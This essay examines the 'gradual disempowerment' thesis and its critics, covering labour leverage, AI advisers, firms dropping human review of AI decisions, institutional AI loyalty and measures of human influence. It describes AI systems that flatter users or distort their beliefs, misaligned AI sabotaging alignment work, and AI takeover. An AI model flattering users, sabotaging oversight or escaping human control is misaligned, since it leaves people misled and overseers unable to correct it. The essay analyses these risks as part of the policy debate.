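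They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, to keep humans in charge. The ban would conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property as a way to keep peace with humans.

Tools that help people work with AI give companies and states a reason to want those people's work, even if a ruler has no goodwill toward them. Drago and Laine admit that this can't last forever, since AI will eventually do the work better without people. They hope that more people will own part of the AI economy by then. The tools would therefore mostly delay the point when people's work is no longer needed, and people would have to gain property or stronger political rights before it arrives.

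### What voters have achieved so far

American politics in 2025 provides some evidence that legislators will still vote against AI companies' wishes. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, although technology companies had lobbied for limits on state laws. In September, California passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law took effect in January 2026.

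Other decisions helped the companies. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Technology investors and executives had announced a campaign fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation.

These were mostly disputes about safety and about who should regulate AI, not about who should receive the income from it. The American investment accounts for newborn children are closer to what people would need under full automation, but $1,000 per child is far too little to live on, and the scheme has no special claim on AI profits. Voters have shown they can influence AI policy but have not yet tried to win a large share of the income from AI.

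### Bargaining while work still matters

Goldstein and Salib rely on voters to notice and correct problems. This may work if automation takes decades. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, machines take twenty years to learn every task, which gives Americans five presidential elections in which to respond. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so people could lose most of their economic power between one presidential election and the next.

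Acting early also has drawbacks. Researchers disagree by decades about when full automation will happen, and a heavy tax on AI now could slow useful inventions to address a problem that may be distant. It makes more sense to start with measures that will do little harm if the forecasts are wrong, such as a small public fund or a rule that humans must approve the use of force.

A law could also include automatic adjustments, such as raising the tax on capital income by one percentage point for every point that labour's share of income fell below 50 per cent. The tax would not rise if AI had little effect on wages. If AI had a large effect, the tax would rise unless opponents persuaded parliament to repeal the law. Without such a law, supporters would have to pass a new tax when workers had less influence.

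Workers may also lose their leverage well before full automation. Suppose company owners can prevent a general strike by accepting a tax that would cost them 10. If the strike would cost them 15, they accept the tax. If machines can do 40 per cent of the work during the strike, the strike would cost them only 9, so they refuse the tax.

Some workers may gain power for a while, because they do the last tasks that machines can't do and the rest of the work depends on them. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. After three days their employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and a few months later the two sides agreed on limits to automation. The contract expires in 2030, and the dockworkers may have less leverage when they bargain again.

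## AI systems that serve their users

When the dockworkers bargain again in 2030, they will probably know whether their position has weakened. People who live on dividends or state payments might notice much less, because they could lose their influence through changes to company law or voting rules that few of them would read. But they could ask an AI system to read everything for them. If it warned them truthfully and acted on their instructions, premise 4 might be false, because people with no work to withhold could still keep institutions serving them.

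AI researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does what the people it works for want. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for systems much more capable than people. Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues assume that someone will find a way, and argue that most of the danger would then disappear.

### Owners and officials who could see it coming

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, makes this case for the economy, culture and the state in turn. People would stop earning wages, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages too, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, as Hanson expects for ems (brain emulations). Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

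The post estimates that dozens of people control the institutions that matter most, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Each would have a selfish reason to stay in charge and an adviser able to explain that the present course would end in disaster. The post says it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power without coordinating to stop it.

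Its author guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But the argument shows at most that somebody would keep control, which is little help to anyone outside the few dozen. The author also accepts that states might stop looking after citizens whose work they didn't need. Premise 4 is about schools, pensions and votes for ordinary people, so it could be true even if a few owners and presidents stayed in charge.

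Letting AI make decisions isn't necessarily a loss in itself. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control of his body, as long as he could have refused. The post compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

The post also suggests leaving most work on the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and powerful AI to help them respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It describes governments that keep rushing to help industries about to collapse but fail to stop people from slowly losing their economic role. If people's influence fell by 2 per cent a year, no single year would feel like an emergency, but about a third of it would be gone after twenty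 years.

Critics and defenders of the paper also disagree about how well aligned AI would have to be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies will set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Fairly well aligned systems would make each generation better aligned than the last, while badly aligned ones might sabotage the work, and the danger would be the more familiar AI takeover. A gradual loss of control would then require AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which the post suggests may be unlikely.

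Kulveit rejected this in a comment on the post. He thinks people could gradually lose power even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and handled conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. Zvi goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, saying that this will happen by default even if developers solve alignment, and that humans are unlikely to survive it for long. Kulveit and colleagues argue more cautiously that the process could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, which they call an existential catastrophe.

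### Who gets good advice

In a lawsuit or an election campaign, how your advice compares with your opponent's matters more than how good it is. Suppose a tenant's chance of beating her landlord in court equals her adviser's share of the two advisers' combined skill. If the landlord can buy an adviser 99 times as skilled as hers, she has a 1 per cent chance. If the landlord has the best adviser available but her cheap one is 90 per cent as skilled, she has a 47 per cent chance.

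Many tenants now go to court without a lawyer, so the second case would be much better for them. Whether AI widens or narrows the gap depends on how much more skill people get by spending more. Extra spending probably soon stops improving advice on an ordinary tenancy. It may keep improving lobbying or plans to take over a company, because each side gains by thinking further ahead than the other.

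Good advice also doesn't help people who can't act on it. A reply on Kulveit's behalf under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. The reply suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection law, so small investors could miss the companies' growth without anyone deceiving them or wishing them harm.

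Governments might keep the most capable AI systems from their citizens, for security reasons or to protect themselves. China already requires public chatbots to follow state rules on political content. Even a government that allowed everyone an AI adviser might require it to obey the law. Such an adviser in East Germany would have told people to stay home from the Leipzig march of October 1989, because the march was unauthorised.

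The post raises the objection to its own position that many people may not want the truth. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies then stop offering systems that are frank about the risks of AI, because frankness makes the companies look bad, and eventually their own staff have no truthful system to consult.

Some evidence suggests that users prefer AI conversations that could mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a team that included Duvenaud searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion or draft a message to a partner that the user sent unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Training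 an AI on those ratings could make its advice worse while making customers more satisfied.

The post's answer is that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check, and that this truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. This is plausible for tax returns and computer code. It is less reassuring for a question like whether a reform will leave voters powerless in thirty years, because nobody can check the answer until it is too late to use it.

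### Two firms with honest advisers

Even perfect advice can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two shipping firms each have people review their AI's decisions. Review is slow, so a firm that drops it takes customers from one that doesn't. The owners of each firm would give up $3 million a year in profit to keep the ability to understand and change what their firm does.

If both firms keep review, each makes $10 million a year. If only one drops it, that firm makes $14 million and the other makes $5 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage and each makes $10 million again. Adding the $3 million for owners who keep review gives the following results, in millions of dollars:

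| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A gets 13, B gets 13 | A gets 8, B gets 14 |
| Firm A drops review | A gets 14, B gets 8 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Firm A's adviser recommends dropping review, because A would get 14 instead of 13 if B kept it and 10 instead of 8 if B dropped it. B's adviser recommends the same for B. Both advisers can correctly predict that each firm will get 10, although each would get 13 if both kept review. Neither adviser has lied or made a mistake, and an owner who ignored the advice while the other followed it would get only 8.

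An enforceable agreement changes the best advice. If both firms sign a contract with a $3 million fine for dropping review, a firm that drops it gets $11 million instead of the $13 million it would get by keeping it, assuming the other firm keeps to the contract. If the other firm doesn't, dropping review brings $7 million instead of $8 million. Both advisers now recommend keeping review. To have this effect, the fine has to be more than $2 million if a court is certain to impose it, or more than $8 million if inspectors catch only a quarter of violations.

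*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that leaders could probably cooperate without a court, because they would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. The first firm to drop review gains 1 that year and loses 3 in every later year. A firm will therefore keep review as long as it values next year's money at least a quarter as much as this year's, and most firms do. But if a firm could bankrupt its rival within a year and then make $20 million a year on its own, it would do better to drop review, however much it valued future money.

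Countries have no court above them, so they would rely on inspections and the fear of retaliation. AI might help with both. The post also describes how inspection could fail because each side needs the other to go first. One country's AI can't verify that another's is trustworthy without examining how its developers trained it, but the second country won't let an AI it can't trust examine anything.

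The shipping example has a weakness that favours the critics. The owners lose much only if they lose control when they stop reviewing the AI's decisions. If each AI faithfully ran the firm for its owners and would hand it back whenever they asked, the owners could stop reviewing its decisions and lose very little. The post argues that an owner could compete by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight.

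Aligned AI would solve the problem for those owners, but it wouldn't help anyone outside the firms. If people used to review the firms' decisions partly to stop ships from polluting a harbour that neither firm owned, both AI systems could serve their owners perfectly while pollution ruined a nearby town's beach. The town's residents would need a law to prevent this, and they would need influence over a government to get one.

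### Whom an institution's AI would obey

Serving a ministry is harder for an AI system than serving a person. A system that ran a health service could follow the minister's orders, the written law, or the wishes of the patients or of the officials who maintained the system. If these conflicted, somebody would have to decide who the users were before the system could do what they wanted.

In his comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit says governments would face an awkward choice about whom their AI should serve. If it served the state as an institution, humans might eventually hold no real power and only approve what the AI recommended. If it served a particular person, such as the American president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

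He thinks large institutions already work somewhat like the first case. The person in charge of a state or a big company often serves it more than controls it, and would soon lose the job by acting against its interests. One of his examples is Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. English kings once had a large say in which customs duties to collect, and they could spend the money. Officials still collect duties in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. AI companies might likewise pay income into accounts in people's names without giving those people any real say in its use.

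A reader replied that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after trying to rule against Parliament's wishes. Later kings gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Louis XVI in France. By this analogy, AI would first have to take over some countries by force. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish that kind of sudden takeover from their own concern.

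The reader has the stronger argument here. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast its power, but the kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Kulveit's choice between serving the institution and serving one person is harder to answer.

A third option is for a constitution to require government AI to obey different people on different matters. Ministers might direct its daily work, while judges could halt it and auditors could inspect it, much as officials answer to several authorities today. That would preserve existing checks on power, provided nobody who controlled the system could rewrite its instructions. But good AI would support a working democracy rather than replace it, because citizens would still have to rely on judges and auditors to use their powers.

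### When harmful ideas stop dying out

All of this assumes that people keep wanting things that are good for them. Ideas can spread even when they harm the people who hold them, but they have usually stopped spreading once the harm became ruinous. In 1856 and 1857, the Xhosa people of southern Africa were under pressure from British colonists, and a disease was killing their herds. Many slaughtered their cattle and destroyed their grain because a prophecy had promised that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Perhaps 40,000 people starved, and the movement collapsed.

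Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has mostly stayed within limits set by people's need to survive and work. A group whose ideas left it unable to farm, fight or raise children would shrink, or copy its neighbours. Machines could weaken these limits by keeping people fed regardless of what they believe, and by spreading ideas without relying on healthy believers.

Suppose 100 people hold a harmful idea. They win 30 converts a year, but the idea ruins 40 believers, who stop spreading it, so the number of active believers falls by 10 per cent a year. If machine-run farms and state payments keep most of the ruined people comfortable and online, the idea might lose only 10 believers a year and grow by 20 per cent. If the idea still ruined 40 people but AI accounts doubled the converts to 60, it would also grow by 20 per cent.

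*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls this one of the paper's best points but doubts that culture would turn against people. It argues that AI might make most films and articles, but people with money would still choose which to watch and read. Those who fell for addictive or destructive material would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were doing well.

Kulveit objected that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely determines them. He cited anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate on Twitter. In his view they also influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk has more than ten million times as much money as the people behind them. The post's author answered that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that people would own the AI systems producing culture.

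Ownership is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the owner of a media company can profit from material that harms its audience. Copying successful people is a better safeguard, but it works slowly and only for harms that others can see. It is much easier to see that a neighbour has stopped eating than that a whole country has lost interest in who governs it.

The reader who had brought up the British kings also recalled that the French court read Voltaire, although he mocked people like them, because hardly anyone who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI might make such wit abundant. Even if groups friendly to human interests paid for only 1 per cent of AI-made material, that material might be almost as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose what appealed to them more. This would protect people from being outspent, but they might still prefer material that flatters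 them.

The post describes how the worst case might develop. In it, people find it profitable to use AI systems that keep more than 99 per cent of what they produce for their own pointless aims. To justify this, people come to believe that AI systems deserve to inherit the future, a view called successionism, and they take warnings as personal attacks. The post's author found this story more convincing than expected but still thought such a large change unlikely, partly because cultures often change as older generations die, which would happen less if people lived much longer.

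### Whether losses spread or get corrected

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which losses in the economy, politics and culture add to one another. Automated purchasing and investment move money from businesses that serve people to businesses that serve machines. Elections continue, but representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. People still make art, but values that favour human welfare disappear from view because they score badly on the measures the machines use. Democracy loses its substance over about thirty years in this scenario, though nobody could predict the timing with any confidence.

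How bad this becomes depends on how strongly each loss affects the others. Suppose people's influence over the economy and their influence over the state each start at 100 points, and automation reduces their economic influence by 10. If each point lost in one reduces the other by half a point, the losses settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in the state. If each point lost reduces the other by 0.9 points, the losses settle at about 53 and 47. If each reduces the other by a full point or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

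The same links can also help people. Suppose workers who lose wages become more politically active, so that each point lost in the economy gains them half a point in the state, and each point gained there restores half a point in the economy. The original loss of 10 points then shrinks to 8. Something like this happened when industrial workers won votes and then welfare states. Goldstein and Salib expect it to happen again, while Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to spread. Nobody has measured how strong these links are, or shown that they would still help people after full automation.

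One institution can correct another only if it doesn't rely on the other for money, information or the enforcement of its decisions. The tax proposed in *Position* would use the state to correct the economy, which can work as long as officials can overrule AI companies and voters can replace officials. If the same companies also wrote the laws, ran the tax office and supplied voters' news, a tax on them would need their cooperation at every stage.

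Kulveit argued in his comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that owning capital would make people depend more on the state, because courts and police enforce property rights. The post's author asked why people would depend on the state more than they do today, when those rights already need enforcement. The difference is probably that people who lose their property today can still work for a living, which they couldn't do under full automation.

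### Measuring influence

If the outcome depends on these links, it would help to know how much influence people have now and whether it is falling. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for all three areas but report no values for them. The table includes some of these measures and a way each could mislead.

| Area | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income, and the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Labour's share has fallen for reasons other than AI, and owners may be happy with the AI's decisions |
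| Culture | The share of popular material made mainly by AI, and how common close relationships with AI are | AI can make material that people asked for and benefit from |
| State | How complex laws are, and how much AI contributes to drafting and applying them | People already write laws that few voters can understand |

Most of these measures show who does the work rather than whom it serves. A parliament could ignore voters even if its members wrote every law themselves, or it could let AI draft every law and still repeal any that voters disliked. A better measure would be how often people get a decision changed when most of them want it changed.

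In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed American policies with what different groups wanted. After accounting for the views of rich people and organised interest groups, they found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on what the government did. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most policies, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Researchers could repeat such studies every few years, but they would have to separate the effects of AI from those of money and party politics.

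Another proposal is a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Anyone building an index that combines the economy, culture and the state has to decide how much a loss in one area matters. Suppose people's influence over each is scored at 90, and the score for the economy then falls to 30. The average of the three scores falls only to 70, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) falls to about 62. If losses spread from one institution to another, the lowest score may be a better warning than either average.
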